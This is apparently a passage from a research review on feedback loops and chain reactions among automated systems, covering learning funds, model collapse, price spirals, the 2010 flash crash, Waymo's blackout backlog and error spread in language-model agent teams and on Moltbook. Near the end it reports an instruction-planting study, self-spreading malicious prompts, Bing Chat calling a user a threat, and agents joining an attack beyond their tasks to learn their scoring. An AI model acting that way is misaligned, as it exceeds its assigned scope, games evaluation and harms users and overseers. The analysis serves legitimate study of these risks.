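| 3 | 70% | 39% |
| 4 | 70% | 98% |
| 5 | 70% | 47% |

The funds overshoot because each one corrects its weights as if the others would not change theirs. With n funds, one round multiplies a small deviation from the balance point by 1 − 0.21(n + 1). For eight funds this is −0.89, so the deviation changes sign every round but slowly shrinks. For nine funds it is −1.1, so the deviation grows until the weight alternates between about 57% and 83%. With fourteen funds, Piliouras and Yu report chaotic behaviour.

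If the fourteen funds start at 20.1% instead of 20%, the weight in round 5 differs by less than half a percentage point. In round 15, the weight is 46% in one course and 37% in the other, and in round 17 it is 35% and 52% respectively. Piliouras and Yu prove that this model is chaotic in a strict mathematical sense when the total influence is large enough. Pairs of courses keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again.

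Lower learning rates delay the problem. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, any fixed group of forecasters reaches a stable point if their learning rates are small enough. In the example, halving the rate raises the largest stable group from eight funds to eighteen. But at any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic again if the funds' total influence increases enough, either because new funds join or because existing ones grow. A fund that tested its learning rate in a small market could therefore find later that the rate is too high, even if the fund has changed nothing.

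The proof of chaos assumes that all the funds start with the same weights and learn at the same rate, so they move together and behave like a single fund with an influence of 14. The instability comes from the combined size of their reaction and doesn't require the funds to disagree. If they updated at different times, their corrections would not all arrive at once, and this proof would no longer apply.

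### Cycles and chaos in games

The fund example is closely related to a *congestion game*, in which an option gets worse as more players choose it, like a road that slows as it fills. Other games can produce cycles with only two learners. In matching pennies, suppose the player who wants the coins to match mostly shows heads. The second player learns to show tails, so the first switches to tails, the second to heads, and the first back to heads. Each learns the right response to what the other was doing, but by then the other has changed.

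Whether such a cycle keeps producing unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how much old data the learner keeps. With its earlier data, it could recognise each stage, but if it trains only on the latest data, it has to learn every stage again. Inputs that vary chaotically can also become familiar. The weights of the fourteen funds stay between 0 and 100%, and after many rounds a fund will have encountered most of the values that occur, even though it can't predict which one comes next.

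Chaos may be common among simple learning algorithms. Hammond and colleagues cite Sato and colleagues (2002) and Galla and Farmer (2013) as evidence that it can occur in a wide range of games. They cite Sanders and colleagues (2018) and Bielawski and colleagues (2021), among others, for the finding that it can become the norm as the number of players grows.

It is much less clear whether this applies to today's most advanced AI systems. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in them. They also point out that chaos is strictly defined only for systems without randomness, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. One of the few relevant demonstrations they found was by Fort (2023), who put GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 in a loop. The results stayed stable for some first inputs but not for others.

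Later experiments have found cycles and texts that never settle, but these don't establish chaos. The paraphrases Wang and colleagues studied alternated between two versions, which is a simple cycle. Tacheny's repeatedly negated sentence kept changing, but the experiment used only one starting sentence, so it couldn't show whether a slightly different one would have led to different texts. To test for chaos, researchers could switch off the random choice of words, change one word in the opening message, and measure how quickly the new conversation diverges from the original. They would need to repeat this many times, because two conversations can also diverge once and then settle into different attractors.

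These experiments also involve models whose parameters stay fixed. Piliouras and Yu's theorems are about learners that update after every round, while developers of large language models usually wait months between retrainings. If such a loop exists between these models, each cycle takes a long time.

### Training on text that other models wrote

In one such slow loop, people post what language models write, and developers collect it from the web to train later models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models get worse when each generation trains on text from earlier ones, an effect known as *model collapse*.

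Rare material is especially likely to disappear when models train on their predecessors' output. Suppose an unusual expression occurs once in 1,000 sentences, and every new model trains on 1,000 sentences from its predecessor. Even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the expression doesn't appear in the next sample. Once it is missing, no later model can learn it. After five generations, it has disappeared in about 73% of cases. Real training sets are vastly larger, but they also contain facts and expressions much rarer than one in 1,000.

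Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the damage is limited if developers keep the original human data and add the new text to it. In the example, the expression would then stay in the training data, because developers would keep the human sentence that contains it.

Keeping the data also slows the build-up of random errors. Suppose each model only has to learn the average length of a sentence. If every generation trains only on a fresh sample from the previous one, each adds a new random error of the same typical size. After ten generations, the variance of the total error is ten times what it was after the first. If each generation instead trains on all the data so far, the tenth sample makes up a tenth of the data, so its random error moves the average by only a tenth as much. The variance after ten generations is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55 times what it was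 after the first, and it never exceeds 1.65 times however long the process continues.

Hammond and colleagues mention this work as preliminary evidence that worries about training on other models' output may be overblown. However, the benefit depends on developers being able to keep human text and distinguish it from model output. A developer who collects a new sample of the web for every model doesn't control how much of it people wrote. The calculation also covers only random errors, which partly cancel out. Errors from a habit that every model shares would go in the same direction each time.

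A habit can spread from one model to another through the shared pool of training text. Suppose that models A and B each write half of the machine-made text, and that each overuses a favourite phrase 1.2 times as much as its training data does. If 25% of the training text comes from people who don't overuse the phrase, the loop gain is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, and the habit slowly fades. If the human share is only 10%, the gain is 1.08, and the habit grows. With the 25% human share, if only A overuses the phrase at the start, by 10 units, both models overuse it by 4.5 units in the next generation. B's text dilutes A's habit, but B also picks it up. If both start out overusing it by 10 units, there is no dilution, and each drops to 9.

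These figures are invented. To measure how far habits spread this way among real language models, researchers would have to separate the effect of shared text from other causes of similarity, such as developers using the same human data and similar training methods.

### Output that returns through a search engine

A model's output can also return to it as input, without any retraining. In February 2023, Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, a chatbot that could search the web. Users soon published conversations in which it was hostile or made strange claims about itself. When someone asked about these reports, the chatbot could find and read them. In one widely reported exchange, a student who had published its confidential instructions asked what it knew about him. It found his posts and described him as a threat.

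Bing Chat's inputs changed because the web now contained descriptions of its own behaviour, so this could happen without any change to its parameters. This loop can be much faster than the one through training data, since a search engine may find a new page within hours or days. Developers can't prevent it by leaving a model untrained on new data to keep it stable.

The posts about Bing Chat were probably unfamiliar to the model in at least one respect, because they described events that happened after its training. Its hostile answers to questions about them also gave users new material to publish. But the loop involved only one AI system, and people chose what to ask it and what to post. It is uncertain how much the search results contributed to the hostility, because the chatbot had been hostile in some conversations before anyone wrote about it. Microsoft could have tested this by asking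 the same questions with web search switched off, or with the reports about Bing Chat removed from the results. If the hostility had continued unchanged, the posts would not have been its cause.

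## Chain reactions in automated trading, pricing and traffic

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes watching both prices climb day after day. Two programs set the prices, and each used the other's latest price as its input.

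### Two sellers and one book

Once a day, a seller called profnath slightly undercut its rival, bordeebook, by pricing its copy at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. This multiplier, called the loop gain, stayed the same however high the prices went.

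The table starts from the first prices Eisen saw and applies the two rules.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 3 | $3,530,662 | $4,486,020 |

Eisen saw bordeebook list the book at $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the price calculated for round 2. Eight more rounds of the calculation give almost exactly the peak price of $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April.

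The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much, so bordeebook's rule was still running. If profnath had also gone back to its old rule, the book's price would have climbed again and returned to its peak in about 51 daily rounds.

Neither rule looks dangerous by itself. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a percent is ordinary retail practice. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. With that margin, prices would have fallen only if profnath had undercut bordeebook by more than 21%.

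Undercutting a rival by a fixed amount, another common rule, would not have stopped the price from spiralling. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could tell their software to stay, for example, $1 below a rival. Combined with bordeebook's rule, this would make prices keep rising once bordeebook's price was above about $4.70, and most new books cost more than that.

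The book prices came from a real feedback loop between two automated systems, but the three tests don't quite fit this case. A rule that multiplies a price by 1.27 wasn't trained on anything, so it has no familiar inputs, and it does the same at $10 as at $10 million. For a program that had learned its pricing from past sales, a rival's price of $2 million would probably have been out-of-distribution, and the program might have raised its own price in response or ignored the rival's. According to the report Hern quotes, some sellers' software in 2012 did analyse data to find the price most likely to win a prominent place on the site. Two of those programs interacting would have been a better test of how learned systems affect each other.

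### The flash crash, minute by minute

The US flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved thousands of traders, and researchers still disagree about its causes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. The crash centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Worries about European government debt had already pushed markets down that day, and waiting buy orders for the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

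At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it held. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to New York Times coverage quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that also reproduces the regulators' summary. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it completed the sale in 20 minutes. In a similarly large sale within the previous year, when staff shared the work with programs that took account of price, the company needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

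High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell about 3%.

This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of their value that morning.

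In a simplified calculation, selling and volume can keep increasing each other if contracts change hands often enough. Suppose the fund sells 1,000 contracts and each one changes hands *h* times within a minute, counting the fund's own sale. That adds 1,000*h* to the volume, so the program sells another 90*h* contracts in the next minute. The loop gain is 0.09*h*, which is above 1 if each contract changes hands at least 12 times. Contracts circulated very quickly for a few seconds in the burst at 2:45, but the actual gain is unknown because the burst doesn't show how often the fund's own contracts changed hands.

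At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the halt. Trading then restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved beyond set limits. Around 2:45, these pauses took effect, and staff had to decide whether to resume. They checked whether the strange prices came from faulty data, how much their firms had gained or lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades. Several firms told the regulators they had feared that a catastrophe had happened that they didn't yet know about and that their strategies weren't designed to handle. Some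 firms resumed but offered less attractive prices, and a significant number withdrew completely.

With so few buyers left, some sell orders were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that firms post only because they must always quote something. Some shares sold for a penny, while others, for which sellers were missing, sold for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulatory body later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00, firms had had time to check their data and systems, and most prices were back to normal.

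### How much the algorithms contributed

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said the day after the report's publication date that there was "no one culprit". The report itself emphasises the interaction between the fund's program and the high-frequency traders, which it says can quickly drain a market of buyers.

The most detailed evidence on the high-frequency traders comes from *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Their records identified the account behind every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, more than 15,000 accounts in all. They selected the accounts that bought and sold all day but held little, and called the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price changed.

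The High Frequency Traders tended to buy in the same seconds as the price rose and to sell as it fell, both during the crash and on the three days before. The Market Makers normally bought as the price fell, but they changed their pattern during the crash. They also kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the halt, while the High Frequency Traders sold.

The high-frequency firms could have worsened the crash even though their trading pattern didn't change. A program that always sells when the price falls does little harm while plenty of others are buying, but it can deepen the fall once those buyers have left. The two Amazon sellers' pricing rules didn't change either. In the abstract of a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by "demanding immediacy", that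 is, insisting on trading at once, ahead of others.

Much of the crash can also be explained without a loop. In the 13 minutes after the fund's sale began, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500, so together they could not have absorbed the difference. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Huang and Wang (2008), in which a large enough sale overwhelms the market's intermediaries and causes a crash, even if there is no bad news and the intermediaries don't set each other off.

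Accounts even differ on how the fund sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed an order that would trade immediately, and only made offers for others to accept. If so, it's harder to blame the program for pushing the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen (2016), whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite against Nanex's claim, found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

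The recovery is the best evidence that the amount of selling was not the whole problem. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 more than twice as fast, finishing by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. So the market could absorb the fund's sale once other buyers had returned. The regulators suggest that prices may have been moving too fast before the halt for slower buyers to step in.

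CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the halt with letting participants supply the missing orders and "ultimately leading to the market rally". The company has an interest in defending its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account, since the price stopped falling within seconds. A halt also interrupts the loop, because programs have no new trades to react to. But the E-Mini had already lost more than 5% in under five minutes, so bargain hunters might have arrived anyway, and a single halt isn't enough evidence to tell whether it caused the recovery.

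The crash in the E-Mini market looks like the book-price loop with more participants. The fund's program followed a fixed rule and sold more because of trading that its own sales had helped cause. The high-frequency traders fail the second test on this evidence, because their behaviour followed its usual pattern. However, an average over 16 accounts could hide a change in one or two. It's also unclear how much of the traders' software was learned, because Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts by their trades and did not have the code.

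The share market comes closer to passing. Prices moved outside the limits that firms had set for their systems, so the systems stopped trading, which made prices even stranger for everyone still in the market. Each firm that left could push prices past another firm's limit. But the regulators' summary doesn't trace which withdrawal led to which, and people made many of the decisions to stay out. The systems also paused at fixed thresholds, not because of anything they had learned. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it made the market worse because so many firms did it at the same time.

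### Trading agents built on language models

The fund's program in 2010 reacted to one number, the trading volume. A trading agent built on a language model can also read news, messages and its own earlier notes, and the wording of any of these may affect what it does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, lists sensitivity to small changes in wording among the weaknesses of current language-model agents. A firm could therefore see such an agent buy when tested on a falling market, then sell in a similar market because a headline was phrased differently.

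Reid and colleagues also distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet in the open with no central authority. Futures exchanges resemble the second. In 2010, each firm could pause its own program, but only the exchange could stop all of them at once.

Replaying the prices of 6 May 2010 would be a poor test of these agents. A language model has probably trained on many descriptions of that afternoon, so it might buy at the bottom because those descriptions mention the recovery. It would then look much steadier than it is.

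Researchers could study these chain reactions better in a simulated market. They could fill it with language-model agents, add one very large sale, and measure how far the price falls. They could then repeat the run several times, each time replacing more of the agents with traders that follow fixed rules. If the price fell less with each replacement, the agents would be making the fall worse. But agents built on the same model might all sell in the same second because they interpret the same price in the same way, which would be a correlated failure rather than a feedback loop. To tell the two apart, the researchers could delay the price data so that the agents couldn't see each other's latest trades. Sales that still happened together would have a common cause.

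### Speed changes along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car in front. In tests with lines of cars using it, small changes in speed have grown from one car to the next. Delay is one reason this can happen. When the car in front slows down, the following car takes a moment to respond and gets too close, so it has to slow down more than the car in front did to restore the gap.

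Suppose every car slows down by 10% more than the car ahead of it. If the leading car slows by 1 km/h, the tenth car behind it slows by 2.6 km/h and the twenty-fifth by nearly 11 km/h. A test with a single pair of cars could easily miss the extra 0.1 km/h.

On an ordinary road, this is one-way error propagation. The cars at the back don't affect the leading car, so the line fails the third test however much the disturbance grows. On a ring road, the same cars would form a loop. With 25 cars, a 1 km/h slowdown by the leading car would come back to it as a slowdown of nearly 11 km/h.

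The controllers in such systems typically follow fixed formulas, and a change of a few kilometres per hour is well within what their engineers planned for. A slowdown can therefore grow as it passes down the line of cars without any learning or unfamiliar inputs. However, if the cars ahead turned a gentle slowdown into a sudden stop, a learned driving system at the back could still face an unfamiliar situation.

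### Robotaxis in a power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Some blocked intersections, according to local journalists quoted in Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, a news report, describes an early complaint to the city's 311 line about a robotaxi stopped at an intersection with a dark traffic light. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it on Sunday evening. On Monday, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called for a hearing.

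Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had already designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But a car would sometimes request confirmation that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited a long time for an answer, which added to the congestion.

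Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He also speculates that poor handling of a queue of requests could cause "spiraling delays", longer than a shortage of staff alone would explain.

As a hypothetical example, suppose remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and robotaxis send 11. The backlog grows by one car a minute and reaches 30 after half an hour. Now suppose waiting cars also get in the way of other robotaxis, which then need help too, so that every 20 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. After half an hour, the backlog is 66 instead of 30.

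The difference matters more when some of the power returns and ordinary requests drop to 9 a minute. The backlog would shrink if blocked streets caused no extra requests, but the 66 waiting cars cause more than 3 extra a minute, so the total is above 12 and the backlog keeps growing. Only a backlog of fewer than 20 cars would clear by itself. Taking cars off the road would reduce ordinary requests and unblock other cars. During the real power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

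Waymo reported how many dark traffic lights its cars crossed, but not how many requests they made or how long they waited. Its account therefore confirms that there was a backlog, but doesn't show whether blocked cars added to it. Before the company gave its explanation, Smith raised two other possibilities. The power cut might have interrupted wireless communication, or the cars might have rejected the remote staff's suggestions. Waymo's account supports the backlog explanation, but doesn't rule out that these other problems affected some cars.

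Many of the stops were correlated failures with a shared cause, the power cut. The stopped cars could also have started a loop. A car stopped in an intersection is an unusual obstacle for the next robotaxi, which stops too and makes the first harder to move. That would meet the second test, and perhaps also the third if the growing jam put the first car in a situation it had rarely encountered. To check this, an investigator would need the cars' logs to see whether a robotaxi asked for help because of a dark traffic light or because another robotaxi was in its way.

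Unlike the Amazon sellers' programs, Waymo's cars rely partly on machine learning, for example to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do. But the delays came at least partly from a procedure for asking people for help, which had only worked when few cars needed it at the same time. Waymo may therefore have trained its cars to handle a dark traffic light quite well and still had a jam.

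Waymo responded by revising the confirmation procedure and giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. These changes should reduce the number of requests in the next power cut, but they do less for robotaxis that are already blocking each other. Smith points out that staff might have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent.

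## How unusual behaviour spreads through groups of language-model agents

Developers now combine language-model agents into teams that write software, analyse data or answer questions. An agent can affect every other agent that reads what it writes. If one produces something odd, the others may copy it, go along with it because most of the group seems to agree, or come across it later in a shared memory or message board.

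A behaviour *spreads* when more agents adopt it. Agents *amplify* it when they make it more extreme as they pass it on. Suppose one sales agent offers customers a 10% discount. If forty other agents also start to offer 10%, the discount has spread. If instead a second agent offers 15% and a third offers 25%, they have amplified it.

A small deviation can also reach a whole group even if it shrinks each time an agent passes it on. Suppose one agent offers a 10% discount, and each agent influences three others, which offer discounts 0.8 times as large as its own. The fourth step adds 81 agents, but they offer only about 4%.

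### Errors that agents copy from each other

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in teams of agents and counted how many agents adopted it. They used six popular software packages for building such teams, two for each of three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a manager exchanges messages with the workers. In a mesh, every agent sends its messages to the whole team.

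The researchers introduced the error by adding a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the error if it repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it. In five of the six packages, the error eventually reached every agent, including in teams that had a reviewer or a quality tester. It moved along the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to the workers as soon as the manager had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached almost every agent within three steps.

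Repetition helps explain how fast the error spread in the meshes. Xie and colleagues fitted an equation in which every message from an agent that has adopted the error gives the recipient a fixed probability of adopting it too. This probability was 92% in the chains and 37% in the meshes. But an agent in a mesh that receives the error from three other agents in the same round has three chances to adopt it, which raises the probability to 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. The fitted probability that an agent would later drop the error was never above 2.5% per round, so agents rarely corrected themselves.

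In the star-shaped groups, an error that started with the manager reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in the LangGraph package and 15.9% in CrewAI, because it could reach the other workers only through the manager, which usually didn't pass it on. The same managers readily adopted the error when it was in their own instructions.

That is hardly surprising, because an agent that doubted its own instructions would be of little use. Xie and colleagues also tried inserting a bare false claim as an ordinary message. Depending on the type of task, the claim ended up in the final result in at most 3.3% of runs in one chain package, LangChain, and in 5 to 47% of runs in the other, MetaGPT. These figures count spoiled results rather than agents, so they aren't directly comparable with those from the first experiment. But they suggest that the notice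 spread so well partly because it had the authority of an instruction.

Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to correct as a project goes on. When they intervened at step 2, the team had produced wrong material for an average of 1.0 rounds, compared with 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step 6. A later correction leaves more to fix, but these numbers don't show that it is more likely to fail.

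The researchers call this process "cascade amplification", but they measured spread. Their measure recorded only whether each agent relied on the notice, so it couldn't have detected the behaviour becoming more extreme. The notice was also an ordinary kind of text, which an agent could believe without being out-of-distribution.

Errors can also shrink as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which each agent refined the previous agent's answer. They scored each answer for hallucinations (fluent claims that are false or unsupported). In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. The refinements also slightly reduced the answers' factual consistency and quality.

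The two studies are compatible. The later agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains received another agent's draft to improve, so any mistake reached them in that draft and not in their own instructions. The same is true of a manager that receives a worker's mistake. A team may therefore filter out many of its members' errors and still pass on an error it received as an order.

Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent by themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, says that such attacks have so far remained proofs of concept.

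### Conformity to an apparent majority

An agent may also give up its own answer because the others seem to agree on a different one. This is a problem for developers who use several agents to check each other. Suppose three agents each get a question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the second and third agents always go along with the first, every vote is unanimous and 10% of the votes are wrong.

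Agents built on the same model can also agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. This is a correlated failure, and Reid and colleagues point out that it makes the agents' agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Developers could distinguish correlated failure from influence by recording each agent's answer before the discussion. If the agents already shared the error, the discussion didn't cause it. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Zhu and colleagues, who found a strong relationship between an agent's confidence in its first answer and its later conformity.

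Conformity can suppress odd behaviour as well as spread it. Ko and Geiping mention a proof by Estornell and Liu (2024) that models with similar abilities converge to the majority opinion. One agent with a strange belief should therefore adopt the ordinary view, unless most of the group already shares the strange belief. Ko and Geiping also cite Chuang and colleagues (2024), who found that simulated groups lean towards views that agree with the scientific evidence.

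Conformity can even create a majority where none existed, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Most of their groups consisted of 24 copies of a single model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1). The experimenters repeatedly picked two agents from a group at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only the results of its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Every model's groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all models except Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

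Groups could favour one letter even when single agents had no preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without any history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one game, they nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not. But after two failures in a row, their choice depended on which letter they had tried first. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This made M slightly more common, so more agents found that M matched and kept using it. Testing only new agents, one at a time, would not have revealed this bias.

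Ashery and colleagues then started groups in complete agreement on one letter and introduced agents that always played the other. These committed agents could convert the whole group if there were enough of them. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2. In a similar experiment with people, it was about 25%.

One committed agent may have been enough in the 2% case because agreement on the less favoured letter was fragile. With Llama 3.1, groups that started on that letter switched to the other without any committed agents. The Llama 3 agents also remembered only three games instead of five, so they had less evidence for the old convention. The range from 2 to 67% therefore reflects differences in the experiment as well as between models.

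These results only concern how behaviour spreads, since one letter can't be more extreme than another. The committed agents influenced the others but ignored what the others did. The game rewarded agents for matching, so conforming was the right strategy, and the experiment doesn't show that agents would give up a correct answer to fit in.

Groups of models don't always settle on one view. Ko and Geiping mention work by Shimao and colleagues (2026) that describes chaotic regimes in networks of models that exchange opinions.

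### Shared memory and message boards

A message affects the agents that receive it, but a note in shared memory can also affect agents that start work after the agent that wrote it has stopped. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a conceptual argument, not backed by measurement, that false beliefs could build up this way. In this account, agents treat stored statements as established facts, repetition makes a claim look better supported, and nobody checks a claim before agents save it and use it again.

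In an invented example, a scheduling agent misreads an email and writes in its team's shared notes that a supplier is probably closed on Fridays. Three other agents read this, move their orders to Thursday and record the reason there. A fifth agent then finds four notes that agree, although all four come from one misread email. Deleting the first note would no longer solve the problem, because the other three would remain.

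The error can also return to the agent that made it. When the scheduling agent next checks the notes, it finds that three other agents seem to confirm its guess, so it changes "probably closed" to "closed". This small feedback loop makes the claim stronger as well as more common, even if none of the agents encounters anything unfamiliar.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 90% of 533 OpenAI agents already using a shared message board joined an attack outside the scope of their assigned tasks. It found that they joined mainly to find out how those tasks would be scored. OpenAI says such boards had appeared in training since May, so unfamiliarity may not explain why the agents joined.

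### How much of Moltbook came from people

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Posts soon appeared in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Trout and colleagues write that the agents created the religion spontaneously, but Li (2026) concludes in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of the posts that made the site famous.

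People had the opportunity to influence what appeared on the site. Li cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Four accounts, which Li identifies as a bot farm, wrote about 32% of the comments in his data.

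Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. The software behind most of the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. He classified accounts with a result below 0.5, which indicates regular posting, as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. Li also traced six viral topics to the accounts that posted about them first. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one followed suggestions built into the site, and one was unclear.

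A security breach offered a way to check this method. It took the site offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. This fits Li's interpretation, because owners who were paying close attention would have reconnected their agents first.

But the shutdown could also have distorted the classification. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap when the site was down. With 20 gaps, its score would be above 1.5, so it would count as human-influenced unless Li excluded the shutdown. The timing scores also had no significant relationship with signs of human involvement in the text, such as advertising. Li takes this to mean that timing and text reveal different kinds of influence, but it could also mean that one of them is a poor indicator.

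Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is acting independently either, because its owner can write a description of its personality. An agent told to be a prophet may preach every four hours without further prompting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first three and a half days, could not verify that the posts came from autonomous agents rather than people or simple bots. The share of posts that people wrote or prompted is therefore uncertain, but it was large enough that the strangest posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone.

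### What spread on Moltbook

A person may start a trend that agents then spread among themselves, so knowing where a post came from isn't enough to tell how other agents reacted to it. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents from the site's first month. The clearest case of spread was a scheme for trading digital tokens that agents took part in by publishing short posts in a fixed format. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of everything posted that day.

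The nearly identical posts show that the habit spread enormously but wasn't amplified. It's uncertain whether the agents picked it up from each other, because their owners may have told them to collect tokens in the hope that the tokens would be worth money. We can't tell from Li's data, which contain fewer posts for two weeks than Feng and colleagues counted on 9 February alone and so probably leave out most of this burst.

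Some agents objected to the trend. Token posts appeared in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in which agents in these 160 communities discussed the scheme, and about a third of those posts were complaints. One agent complained that there were "zero actual conversations" left.

Hostility could spread too, but it doesn't seem to have escalated much. When conflict appeared early in a discussion, more was likely to follow, but individual agents that met hostile comments tended to withdraw rather than respond with hostility. The topic may partly explain why early conflict was followed by more, since a divisive subject can cause arguments throughout a discussion without one argument causing the next.

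The site's structure gave agents few chances to influence each other back and forth. About two thirds of posts received no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations reached a reply to a reply. Two agents commented on each other's posts in only 2.9% of cases. Agents could still influence each other indirectly, through the posts that everyone saw, but few exchanges lasted long enough to drift the way conversations between two chatbots can.

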